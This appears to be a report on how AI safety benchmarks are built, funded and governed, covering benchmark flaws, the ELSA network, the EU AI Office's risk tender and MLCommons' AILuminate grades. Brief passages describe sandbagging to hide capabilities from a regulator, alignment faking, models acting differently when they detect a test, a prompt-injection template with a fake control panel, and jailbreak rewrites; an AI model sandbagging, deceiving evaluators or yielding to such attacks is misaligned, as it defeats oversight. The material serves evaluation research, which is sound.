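| Commercial interests | Companies use scores to sell models and gain little from exposing weaknesses | Give control of the test to someone independent |
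| Gaming | Only 4 of 24 language-model benchmarks came with scripts to replicate the results | Hide test items and rerun the top entries |
| Popularity mistaken for quality | A benchmark can become standard because a successful model used it | Choose by fit to the task, not by citations |
| Saturation | Models reach perfect scores and the test stops separating them | Add harder items in regular rounds |
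| Unknown dangers | Asking ChatGPT to repeat "poem" for ever made it output training data | Add open-ended red teaming and bug bounties |

The review establishes that these problems occur, but it can't show how common they are, because Eriksson and colleagues looked for papers whose main purpose was criticism, followed the references between them, and left out most papers that introduce new benchmarks. They also considered mainly automated tests, so the review largely excludes contests with human attackers. Several of the problems, especially gaming and commercial interests, still apply to those contests.

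Eriksson and colleagues consider the nine problems unresolved, because it is unclear how well the proposed remedies work or how widely people use them. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025), a summary of the review, concludes that policymakers should help users work out which benchmarks to trust.

### Does the score measure the right thing?

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports the proportions that the Joint Research Centre's review lacks, based on 29 expert reviewers' examination of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but 48% of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty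 estimates or statistical tests to compare models. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known set of 160 "harmful" requests includes one for tips on using adult dating apps, which most people would not consider harmful. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy and answering two clearly would not. The earlier study that used these requests had reported attack success rates of over 80% in this category against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model that answers harmless requests is being helpful, and a test that counts those answers as failures rewards refusal.

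A score can also reflect abilities that nobody meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a fixed format, so a model may fail because it gets the format wrong. They advise testing such skills separately.

### Contamination and overfitting

The standard way to deal with contamination is to use a hidden or newly written test set. Eriksson and colleagues describe how Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 in 2023 on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. The model regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later, which suggests that it had memorised the earlier ones. Developers rarely give outsiders the information they need to check whether a model was trained on test data. In a 2024 study of 30 models, which Eriksson and colleagues also cite, only nine came with a report on how much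 the training and test data overlapped.

Outsiders can't check hidden test sets for wrong labels, so they have to trust whoever keeps the data. Refreshing the test items makes scores harder to compare over time, as in the early VOC contests. Using attackers who adapt to each defence largely prevents developers from training on the test, since they can't train on an attack that nobody has written yet, but the results are harder to repeat.

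Leaderboard scores can reveal information about the answers to a hidden test set. Suppose a team submits 100 sets of random yes-or-no answers to a leaderboard with 300 hidden questions. Each set is right about half the time, but the best of the 100 will score around 57%. If the team keeps that set, it will appear to do better than chance. Organisers can reduce this problem by limiting submissions and basing the final ranking on a second hidden set that nobody has received scores for.

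As a further safeguard, *The Ladder* (2015) proposes that the leaderboard show a new score only if it clearly improves on the team's previous best. On 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest, this rule produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method. Overfitting may therefore have been mild in that contest, which had 12,000 test items. A security benchmark with a few hundred attacks has much less protection against overfitting.

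### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if something in the prompt suggests it is being tested. Keeping the items secret doesn't prevent this, because the clue may be an invented company name or an unusually tidy inbox rather than a question the model has seen before.

Eriksson and colleagues discuss a related problem, sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They cite van der Weij and colleagues (2024), who instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. The models did so while keeping their scores on tests of harmless ones, so a developer could hide a capability from a regulator. The experiment doesn't show that models sandbag without instructions, although the review also cites experiments in which models appeared to fake agreement with safety goals or hide their objectives.

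The effect could also make a model look less safe. The most widely successful attack template in the indirect prompt injection contest combined a claim that the agent was in a simulated environment with a fake control panel, so the claim may not explain the template's success. But if models are less careful when they treat a situation as simulated, an obviously artificial test could overstate how often attacks succeed in real use.

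Organisers can make tests more realistic, as Dziemian and colleagues did by building their coding scenarios from real software projects and records of real sessions. They can also run the same scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and compare the results. A large gap suggests that the ordinary score may not carry over to real use, but a small gap is weaker evidence that it will, because both versions may contain clues the organisers haven't noticed.

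## How the European Union organises and contracts this work

A benchmark needs upkeep long after a contest ends, and the European Union pays for this kind of work mainly through grants and procurement contracts. With a grant, researchers propose a programme, the EU covers their costs, and they normally own and publish what they produce. With a procurement contract, the EU specifies a service, chooses a bidder and decides who may see the results. ELSA, the network behind the malware and invoice contests, had a grant. The European Commission's AI Office uses contracts. It supervises general-purpose AI models, which companies can build into many different products.

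### ELSA's members and money

The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken coordinated ELSA from September 2022. The grant was due to end in August 2025, but the Commission extended it by a year, according to *European Research Network of Excellence "ELSA" Extended until August 2026*, a notice from CVC, a member institute near Barcelona. The notice lists 26 founding members, which matches the coordinator, 18 participants and seven partners listed on CORDIS. Three of the participants registered as small or medium-sized firms, and all seven partners are in Switzerland or the UK. Fifteen more members joined later, according to an ELSA press release, bringing the total to 41 if none had left.

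The *ELSA Project* page of the University of Cagliari, a participant, gives the budget as €7,434,058.75, while ELLIS announced €10 million at the launch. The difference may be national funding for the Swiss and British partners, because Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, does not normally pay such partners. On the lower figure, the coordinator and the 18 participants had about €1.86 million a year between them. Shared equally, that would be just under €100,000 a year each, roughly enough for one researcher and little for running a competition as well as doing the research.

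The research agenda of the ELSA network, *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023), sets three long-term goals: AI systems that provably withstand attacks, ways for organisations to train models together without exposing their data, and human control over automated decisions. Researchers pursued these goals in six use cases: health, autonomous driving, robotics, cybersecurity, media and document intelligence. ELSA lists shared ownership of the use cases as one of its links with industry.

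The network preferred mathematical guarantees to defences that merely seem to work. ELLIS Freiburg's *What is ELSA?* argues that relying on such defences alone leads to an arms race with attackers. The invoice contest, with its privacy proofs, fits this view better than the malware contest. But nobody has a comparable proof for most of what an AI assistant does.

ELSA also funded outside firms. In its first open call, it chose six of 81 applicants to work on specific use cases. By the time of the extension, its calls had given twelve start-ups and small firms €60,000 each, according to CVC. The total of €720,000 is nearly a tenth of the budget reported by the University of Cagliari.

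An Executive Board ran the network and met with separate ethics, industrial and scientific boards when it needed them. This keeps overhead low, but a board that meets only on request may hear about a problem late. Organisers who expect disputes over hidden data or a partner's products could give such a board fixed meeting dates and the right to raise matters itself.

### What ELSA had delivered by half-time

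CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the network's own account, covers the first 18 months of its original three-year term, to the end of February 2024. The members began with a workshop to agree on a common framework for the benchmarks. The shared platform, where entrants download data, submit results and see their rankings, had been working since June 2023, and all six use cases had published datasets and metrics on it. The account lists only three workshops and one competition, all described as "being organized", so it is unclear how many had already taken place.

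The count of six benchmarks to one competition suggests that publishing data and a metric was easier than running a competition. A competition also needs a deadline that suits a conference, a reason for strangers to enter, and staff to check their work. The 2025 malware contest drew few entrants, which suggests that competitions remained difficult to run.

Over the same 18 months, the members published more than 120 papers. Academic careers depend on papers, so a research network will tend to produce them even if the grant doesn't require them. A funder who wants competitions should therefore name them in the grant agreement and set a target for the number of outside entrants.

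Robustness and privacy suited contests better than human oversight did, because a program can count missed malware or a reviewer can check a proof. Work on human oversight produced interviews, an analysis of how governments regulate AI, and methods for making systems easier to interpret. Each of these would be hard to reduce to a single score on a leaderboard.

ELSA's use cases date from its proposal, which answered a 2021 call, and none of them is a chatbot or an AI agent. Its members have since added work on privacy in foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks), and the network supported the 2024 contest on chatbots that held a secret. Grants allow this kind of change because the researchers set much of their own agenda.

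### After the grant

ELSA's funding ended on 31 August 2026. In its final year, ELSA presented slides that list several follow-on projects. One of them, ELLIOT, develops large models that handle several kinds of data. A doctoral and postdoctoral scheme called ELLE was in negotiation, another EU proposal was under review, and an application to the German research ministry was in preparation. The slides also announce hackathons on AI and cybersecurity. None of these entries mentions upkeep of the benchmark platform.

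A server can keep running after its grant ends if a member institute pays for it, as happens with many academic benchmarks. But nobody is then obliged to correct wrong labels or answer entrants' questions. Researchers who plan to use an ELSA benchmark should download the data and scoring program now, note the version, and ask the team behind that use case who maintains the benchmark.

ELSA was funded for four years, less than half as long as the earlier PASCAL network. The most obvious new source of money came too late to prevent a gap. The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (2026), which manages some of the EU's cybersecurity research funding, set 15 September 2026 as the deadline for proposals to a call that includes a topic on secure AI. That was two weeks after ELSA ended, and evaluators need months to choose the winners.

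### The AI Office's tender

In May 2025 the Commission invited bids to help the AI Office assess the risks of general-purpose models (MLex, *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission*, 2025). The tender was worth €9,080,000 (The EU AI Act Newsletter, *AI Office Tender*), and bidders could apply for any of its six lots separately. Five lots each cover one kind of risk, and the sixth covers software for testing AI agents.

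The tender notice, European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, sets much the same tasks for all five risk lots:

1. Hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, a set of scenarios and thresholds at which a risk becomes serious.
2. Build new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission.
3. Fit existing public evaluations into the same framework.
4. Write a reference procedure and a template for reports, so that different assessments follow the same steps.
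5. Carry out complex evaluations on request, such as red teaming.
6. Brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and techniques for drawing out what a model can do.

ELSA published benchmark tasks that anyone could try, and learned which methods did best. The AI Office instead wants to find out whether a particular company's model is dangerous, using a test that the company has not seen.

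### A worked case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk

A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling, as the other members. Of the three subcontractors, GovAI contributes to the threat models, Nemesys Insights provides expertise on the weapons, and Equistamp builds evaluations. The work will take three years.

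A risk model turns a vague worry into quantities that somebody can try to measure. Suppose a harmful project requires $m$ steps. A person without expert training completes step $j$ with probability $p_j$ using ordinary sources, and with probability $q_j$ when an AI model helps. If the steps are independent, the AI model multiplies the person's chance of completing the whole project by

$$U=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\frac{q_j}{p_j}.$$

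In an invented example, a project has four steps, and a person has a 20% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, the person completes the project 0.16% of the time. If an AI model raises the chance of success on two of the steps to 60%, the person completes it 1.44% of the time, nine times as often. A benchmark on only one of those two steps would show a threefold improvement and understate the effect. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because someone who manages one difficult step is probably more skilled than average and more likely to manage the next.

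The example also shows why a threshold on $U$ alone is not enough. Nine times a negligible chance may still be negligible, for instance if one step needs a material that hardly anyone can obtain. The AI Office therefore also needs an estimate of the absolute risk, which is much more uncertain.

A question-and-answer benchmark can show what a model knows, but not how much it helps a person. An uplift study measures this directly by comparing people who work on a task with the model to people who work on it without. It is often expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from $p$ to $q$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

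$$n=\frac{7.84\,[\,p(1-p)+q(1-q)\,]}{(q-p)^2}$$

people. For a rise from 20% to 60%, this is about 20 people. For a rise from 20% to 30%, it is about 290, or 580 in all. The smaller rise still matters, since at two steps out of four it would more than double the chance of completing the project.

This lot was worth €1.8 million, or about €600,000 a year, for six organisations that must also hold workshops, build tools and write briefings. They can't run many studies with 580 participants on that budget. Benchmarks and red teaming will probably supply most of the evidence, with uplift studies reserved for cases where the cheaper tests raise concern.

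Contractors' work for other governments may reduce the cost. SecureBio had already won a contract for similar evaluations from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre (SecureBio, 2026). That experience should help the Commission, but if the two governments have closely related tests, a flaw in one could also affect the other. A developer who has seen the American version might have an advantage on the European one.

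### The other lots

The table shows the value of each lot and the contractors identified in the public announcements.

| Lot | Subject | Value | Contractors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN risk | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
| 2 | Use of AI in cyberattacks | €2 million | Capgemini (lead), Wavestone, LNE |
| 3 | Loss of human control over a model | €1.8 million | – |
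| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risk, such as discrimination on a large scale | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | – |

According to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, the cyber consortium focuses on models that find software flaws, write programs to exploit them or coordinate large attacks. It includes two consulting firms and LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory. ITPro suggests that private firms working with LNE can update test procedures faster than state bodies could alone. It also raises the possibility of compulsory audits before companies release powerful models in the EU. The contract itself cannot impose such audits, because it only gives the AI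 Office technical help in using its powers under the AI Act.

Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, works on sociotechnical risk with several other firms and research organisations, and with academics from Leiden and Oxford. The work runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026), and includes a toolkit for checking compliance. Sociotechnical risk is probably the hardest of the five to score. A program can check whether a model exploited a software flaw, but whether a model discriminates depends on who uses it, for what purpose and in which country.

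The agent-testing lot covers software, cloud support and a method for running many kinds of benchmark. A shared test environment would make results from the other lots easier to compare, but a single misconfigured connection could affect every lot, as one in Irregular's environment affected several developers.

### Late awards and private results

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions concerned safety, security and independent external evaluations. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, and it would then need the contractors' tools.

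FAR.AI announced its contract in February 2026, nine months after the tender opened and six months before enforcement began. The cyber consortium became public much later. In *Capgemini soll EU-Projekt zu KI-Risiken führen*, Hancock (2026) reported it on 5 November, 18 months after the tender opened and almost four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Capgemini may have signed before it announced the contract, but a consortium that started in the autumn would have had little ready when the first requests went out.

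Outsiders can't easily judge what the contractors have produced so far. The announcements by FAR.AI and Technopolis Group describe future work, and neither promises to publish evaluations or results. The limited disclosure is partly deliberate, because the tender reserves the new tools for the Commission, and a published test for weapons-related knowledge could itself be dangerous. The AI Office could still publish a list of the finished tools, the number of tasks in each, how often expert graders agree, and which models it has tested, without revealing any test questions.

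The contractors' independence is another concern. FAR.AI works on two of the lots, and Technopolis Group helped prepare the code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. Few organisations have the necessary expertise, so some overlap is hard to avoid. Large consulting firms may also have clients who build products on the models being assessed. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on this subject and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. At a minimum, each contractor should disclose its income from AI developers and keep its staff off assessments of companies they have recently worked for.

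### New calls and a permanent evaluation capacity

Horizon Europe also funds research on the tests themselves. Ideal-ist's *HORIZON-CL4-2025-04-DIGITAL-EMERGING-04* (2025) sets out the conditions for a topic on assessing general-purpose AI. Projects should start at technology readiness level 2 (an idea on paper) and reach level 5 (a method that works in a realistic setting). Applicants must set aside effort to coordinate with ADRA, the EU's partnership with industry and researchers on AI, data and robotics, and with a central hub for generative AI projects. They should also look for links with other EU, national and regional projects.

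Such requirements can prevent duplicated work like that in the AI Cyber Challenge, where the finalists separately built the same tool. But every link takes meetings and reports, which burden small teams most. A method at level 5 is still a research result, and someone has to maintain it and train people to use it before a regulator can rely on it.

The cybersecurity call that closed in September 2026 has three topics. The largest award the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre names is €20 million, for tools that help developers and assessors check the security of software and hardware. That is more than twice the value of the AI Office's whole tender, although the money will probably be split among several projects.

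In July 2026 the Commission proposed more lasting arrangements. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announces a call to set up an EU evaluation capacity, which should begin work in 2027 and support the AI Office. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Joint Research Centre will also create a secure platform for testing uses of AI in cybersecurity, with simulated environments for operators in fields such as energy and health. According to a European Union factsheet (2026), the plan also includes access to AI Factories, publicly supported computing centres where organisations can train and test models. The plan also includes a contest to develop AI for cybersecurity.

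The tender's contracts end, and its expertise is spread over many firms. The evaluation capacity could address both weaknesses. The Commission's announcement leaves open who will own the tests and whether outsiders will see the results. In it, the Commission describes the new capacity as strengthening "third-party assessment", so the call may again fund a consortium instead of creating a public institute.

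### National laboratories

Some of the most durable organisations in this field are national. France announced INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in early 2025. INESIA coordinates existing bodies, including LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the computer science institute Inria, so the government did not build a new laboratory. This made INESIA quick to set up and gave it experienced staff from the start, but those staff still answer to their own institutions.

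LNE therefore takes part in both national and European work. It can reuse equipment and methods, and it will still exist when the AI Office's contract ends. TNO, a Dutch research organisation with strong public ties, plays a similar role in the sociotechnical lot. Countries without such a laboratory have less influence over how the tests develop, and their languages may get less attention. A European programme can correct this by paying for test items in every official language, which a national laboratory has little reason to do.

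### What to use a grant for, and what to buy

A grant is the better choice when nobody yet knows how to measure a risk. ELSA's data, metrics and papers are public, so outsiders can repeat an experiment, find errors and try ideas the organisers never considered. But a company can also train its system on the public data, which makes a good score weaker evidence for a regulator.

Private tests largely avoid that problem, but errors in them can go unnoticed. The AI Office can check its contractors' public and private evaluations against each other. Suppose both cover the same scenario and older models score about 60% on each. If a new model scores 90% on the public test and 65% on the private one, it may have trained on the public questions. Without the older models' scores, the gap could also mean that the private test is harder.

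Neither route is quick. ELSA's platform opened nine months after the project started, which was itself some time after the 2021 call. The cyber lot took about as long to reach a public announcement as Gray Swan's agent benchmark took to become outdated. Once the AI Office has chosen a contractor, it can make up some of the delay by ordering urgent evaluations. It cannot order them from a research network, whose members decide what to study.

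ELSA's researchers have probably been more useful to the AI Office than ELSA's leaderboards, because a ranking of malware detectors doesn't help the office decide whether a chatbot is safe to sell. The researchers spoke at the AI Office's workshops on evaluating powerful models, wrote an independent study on how to implement the AI Act's transparency rules, and worked with SaferAI on a study of how much AI helps attackers. SaferAI is now part of the CBRN consortium, so some of what ELSA's grant paid for may reach the AI Office through that consortium's contract.

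Like prizes, both kinds of funding leave open who will keep the benchmark running after the money ends. A grant should name the institute that will run the server afterwards and pay it to do so. A contract should require the supplier to hand over working code, hidden answers and instructions. It could also require the Commission to publish tasks once they are too old or too easy to be worth hiding, except where the content is dangerous. Researchers could then find mistakes in the old tasks before contractors repeat them in new ones.

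## Consortia and government networks outside the European Union

A membership body can maintain a benchmark for as long as its members support it, whereas an EU grant for a benchmark ends on a fixed date. MLCommons, an American non-profit whose members include companies and universities, maintains AILuminate, which grades chatbots on how often they give dangerous or otherwise unacceptable answers. Several governments have instead set up institutes that test AI models and compare their methods.

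### How MLCommons agrees on a hazard

MLCommons grew out of MLPerf, a set of tests that measure how fast computers run machine learning. It has over 125 members and affiliates, according to TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, which repeats a press release. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a board that balances universities, small companies and large ones. Anyone may join the working group behind the AILuminate benchmark. Volunteers led the group's eight workstreams, and participants decided by consensus on design questions such as which hazards to test. MLCommons' contractors made most business and infrastructure decisions.

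Many participants work for companies whose models the benchmark grades. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations whose people have contributed. Two of the three chairs came from Stanford and Eindhoven universities, and the third, Peter Mattson, came from Google. Company staff know what developers can realistically measure and fix, but they also help decide what counts as a failure.

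The group agreed on twelve hazards. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass harm. Five more are non-physical: non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, and violations of privacy and of intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on context, so an organisation can leave them out where they do no harm.

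Most of the definitions for crimes and weapons distinguish information from help. A reply may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. Annotators judge the reply, not the prompt, and tend to treat ambiguous cases as harmless.

Under the rule on specialised advice, a reply about medicine, law, money or elections passes if it contains a suitable disclaimer, and annotators do not check whether the advice is correct. A chatbot can therefore recommend the wrong dose of a medicine and pass. Consensus probably encourages rules of this kind, because people who disagree about what good advice is can still agree on whether a reply contains a disclaimer. Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that the standard follows American cultural norms and that the group held no public comment period.

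*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes how the makers of version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark listed the ways it could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on the next version to fix these problems. The published questionnaire for version 1.0 lists the known failure modes and shows whether MLCommons adopted each possible remedy. Other organisers could do the same, so that users can see which known weaknesses the makers left in place.

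### Buying the prompts

MLCommons paid outside suppliers to write the prompts. It invited six of more than 25 candidates to submit full proposals. Six people from MLCommons scored the proposals, and a seventh managed the process without scoring. The three chosen suppliers each wrote about a third of the prompts, spread evenly over the hazards. Their contracts required new prompts, gave MLCommons ownership of them and barred the suppliers from licensing the same material to anyone else.

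Half of the prompts imitate a naive user who asks directly for something harmful, and the rest imitate a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. None imitates an expert attacker who adapts to the model's replies.

| Set of English prompts | Size | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public sample of the practice set | 1,200 | Anyone |
| Rest of the practice set | 10,800 | Those who request it from MLCommons |
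| Official test | 12,000 | MLCommons |
| Reserve | – | MLCommons, which can rotate these prompts into the official test |

These sizes come from Ghosh and colleagues. MLCommons' overview, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public, although only a tenth are available without a request. MLCommons drew the practice and official sets at random from the same pool, so a system that does much better on the practice set than on the official set has probably been tuned to the practice prompts.

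Even the official prompts are not completely hidden from developers. MLCommons tested several commercial systems through their developers' online interfaces, so the prompts passed through the developers' computers. The questionnaire counts this as a failure mode. A developer that kept its logs could in principle find the prompts there, which is a good reason to hold prompts in reserve.

Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 of the prompts for realism, at most 750 in total across four languages. The suppliers passed, but a check of this size would miss problems confined to one hazard in one language.

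### An automated jury

MLCommons uses several language models together to judge the replies because a single model might favour systems from its own developer. It trained some of these models on human-labelled examples, using the majority label from three annotators for each example.

The organisers can adjust how cautious each judge is. If a judge gives a probability $p$ that a reply is safe, its uncertainty is the entropy

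$$H = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

With natural logarithms, $H$ is about 0.06 when the judge is 99% sure and 0.67 when it is 60% sure. A threshold on $H$ lets the organisers balance missed violations against false alarms. The organisers chose to miss as few violations as possible, so the judges raise many false alarms, according to Ghosh and colleagues.

MLCommons keeps secret which models it uses as judges and how it combines their verdicts. Otherwise a developer could put the same judges inside its product, block every reply they would flag, and get a perfect score even if the product wasn't perfectly safe. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the judges score some models more strictly than others.

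### From violations to a grade

A system's score $S$ is the percentage of its replies that the judges consider violations. MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference system:

$$S^{*} = \frac{S_{\text{system}}}{S_{\text{reference}}}.$$

The reference is the worse of the scores of the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, which have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters.

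| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of replies are violations |
| Very Good | $S^{*}$ is at most 0.5 |
| Good | $S^{*}$ is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | $S^{*}$ is at least 1.5 but below 3 |
| Poor | $S^{*}$ is 3 or more |

Suppose the two best accessible systems score 5% and 8%. The reference is 8%, so a chatbot that scores 4% has a ratio of 0.5 and gets Very Good. A year later, somebody releases a small open model that scores 3%. The best two scores are now 3% and 5%, so the reference falls to 5%, and the same chatbot has a ratio of 0.8 and gets only Good. MLCommons intends this, because it wants expectations to rise as models improve. As a result, grades from different years are not comparable without the underlying percentages.

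The reference also differs between hazards. The cut-offs in MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, a report on GPT-4o mini, imply a reference of 11.1% for hate and 24.4% for weapons. A system with 20% violations on both would get Fair on hate and Good on weapons. It could still get Good on weapons with a violation rate as high as 36.6%. False alarms inflate these percentages, but a reader who sees "Good" next to "indiscriminate weapons" is unlikely to guess that the judges may have flagged a third of the replies.

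Ghosh and colleagues are only partly right to argue that false alarms matter less for the grades because they also affect the reference system. Suppose the judges catch every violation but also flag 5% of harmless replies.

| System | True violations | True ratio and grade | Reported violations | Reported ratio and grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4% | 1.00, Good | 8.8% | 1.00, Good |
| A | 1% | 0.25, Very Good | 5.95% | 0.68, Good |
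| B | 12% | 3.00, Poor | 16.4% | 1.86, Fair |

The shared error pulls both systems towards the middle, so the better one loses a grade and the worse one gains a grade. It also makes Excellent impossible, since even a perfectly safe system would score 5%. A system can earn Excellent only if at most 12 of its 12,000 replies are flagged, so if judges flag more than one harmless reply in a thousand, typically no system would earn it.

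### Versions and results

MLCommons released version 1.0 of its LLM safety benchmark on 4 December 2024, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, when MLCommons also promised Chinese and Hindi within the year. Its main page still lists Hindi as in development, and its Chinese results come from an unfinished version 0.5 demo.

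The grades below for the English test come from MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*.

| Grade | Systems |
|---|---|
| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini; Ministral 8B and Mistral Large with output moderation |
| Fair | Ministral 8B and Mistral Large without output moderation |
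| Poor | OLMo 7B |

All of these systems date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced most of them, so the table is of little use for choosing a chatbot today. It does show that output moderation, a filter on what the model writes, raised both Mistral models by one grade. OLMo, whose developers had done less to make it safe, served as a control, and its grade shows that the test can distinguish a weak system from a strong one.

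The French edition of the results page names three systems that qualified but were left out because their providers either prohibit benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results: Grok 3 from xAI, Hunyuan-TurboS from Tencent and a Nemotron model from NVIDIA. The lead author of the AILuminate paper works at NVIDIA. Sponsors could choose to have their systems included. MLCommons deserves credit for publishing the opt-outs, since readers would otherwise think that nobody had declined.

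Companies that advertise a grade may not tune a system to refuse the tested topics selectively, and the advertised system must have the same weights, instructions and filters as the tested one. MLCommons can permanently exclude companies that break these rules, but it relies partly on developers' declarations, and a company that quietly changes its system prompt may be hard to catch.

### Adding an attacker

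AILuminate's safety test covers users with bad intentions but little skill. In a study for MLCommons, the French company PRISM Eval used a program that improves its prompts step by step. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps, so the ordinary grade is a poor guide to how a model would respond to a skilled attacker.

The newer AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark, still a draft at version 0.5, measures how much an attack changes a system's score. MLCommons sends 1,200 ordinary prompts to a system and scores the replies. An attack generator then rewrites each prompt in several ways, for example as role play or in another language, and the same judges score the new replies. The difference between the two scores is the "Resilience Gap". A smaller test does the same for prompts that combine a picture with text, such as a photograph of bleach with the question "Should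 I drink this?"

According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of the 39 systems tested got a lower grade under attack, 29 by one grade and six by two. No system did better than Good. The results show, as the red-teaming contests already had, that jailbreaks work on most models. MLCommons left out the systems' names, as it does for benchmarks in development, so the results don't help anyone choose between products.

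The grades can also obscure how much a system's safety drops under attack. With the published cut-offs of 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, a system that goes from 8% violations to 23% under attack is still graded Good, although its violation rate nearly triples. One that goes from 22% to 24% falls to Fair. The gap between the two rates is more informative, but it makes systems that were already unsafe look better than they are. A system that goes from 40% to 42% has a gap of two points, while one that goes from 1% to 10% has a gap of nine and is still far safer. MLCommons sensibly reports both scores as well as the gap.

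The 1,200 starting prompts are the public sample, so developers may have trained on them. Such training would lower a system's ordinary score without necessarily helping it against the rewritten prompts, and so would exaggerate the gap between the two scores.

In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) published a method for the next version and stressed that it was not a new benchmark. The method first classifies jailbreaks by how they manipulate the model, placing each attack in exactly one category. Organisers can then report how many kinds of attack they have covered and check how accurate the judges are on each kind. A judge that is right 95% of the time overall may still miss most violations in replies to translated prompts, for example. The classification cannot reveal kinds of attack that nobody has found yet.

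### Government institutes as organisers

A government institute doesn't need agreement from the companies it tests, although it usually needs their cooperation to test a model before release. The institutes differ mainly in how much of the work they do themselves.

The UK AI Security Institute contributes software as well as money and staff. Its Inspect framework, which anyone can use for free, divides an evaluation into a dataset, a procedure for getting answers from the model, and a scorer. A team can replace the model without changing the rest, or test a new scorer on old answers. The institute also co-sponsored Gray Swan's 2025 contest and heard the final appeals.

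In the United States, NIST convened a consortium in 2024 with more than 200 members, including AI developers, universities and civil society groups. Members join by signing a research agreement with NIST, which keeps control of the programme. The government's testing centre, previously called the AI Safety Institute and then CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

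The centre also works with individual companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI developed it with the centre and tested about 30 models. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous, and whether they answered did not depend on the balance of risk and benefit.

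On a test of 600 questions, a score of 67% has a margin of error of almost four points, so the order of the top models may be partly due to chance. Scale's researchers also wanted to know how much a novice gains from using a model, but measuring that would require an uplift study. Scale keeps the questions hidden, but its customers include AI developers, and Meta bought a 49% stake in the company in 2025. A government that builds a secret test with such a partner should disclose who at the company can see the questions.

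Singapore works through both a government institute and a foundation. The AI Verify Foundation is a non-profit that belongs to the government agency that ran the red-teaming challenge on cultural bias. It helped develop AILuminate and leads the work on its Chinese version. The foundation gives Singapore, a small country, a say in an industry benchmark that it could not easily have built alone.

Japan's institute has organised its work mostly through joint exercises with other countries. Korea's institute has also taken part in these exercises and has paid for test scenarios with AIM Intelligence. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing body, has contributed to MLCommons' working group.

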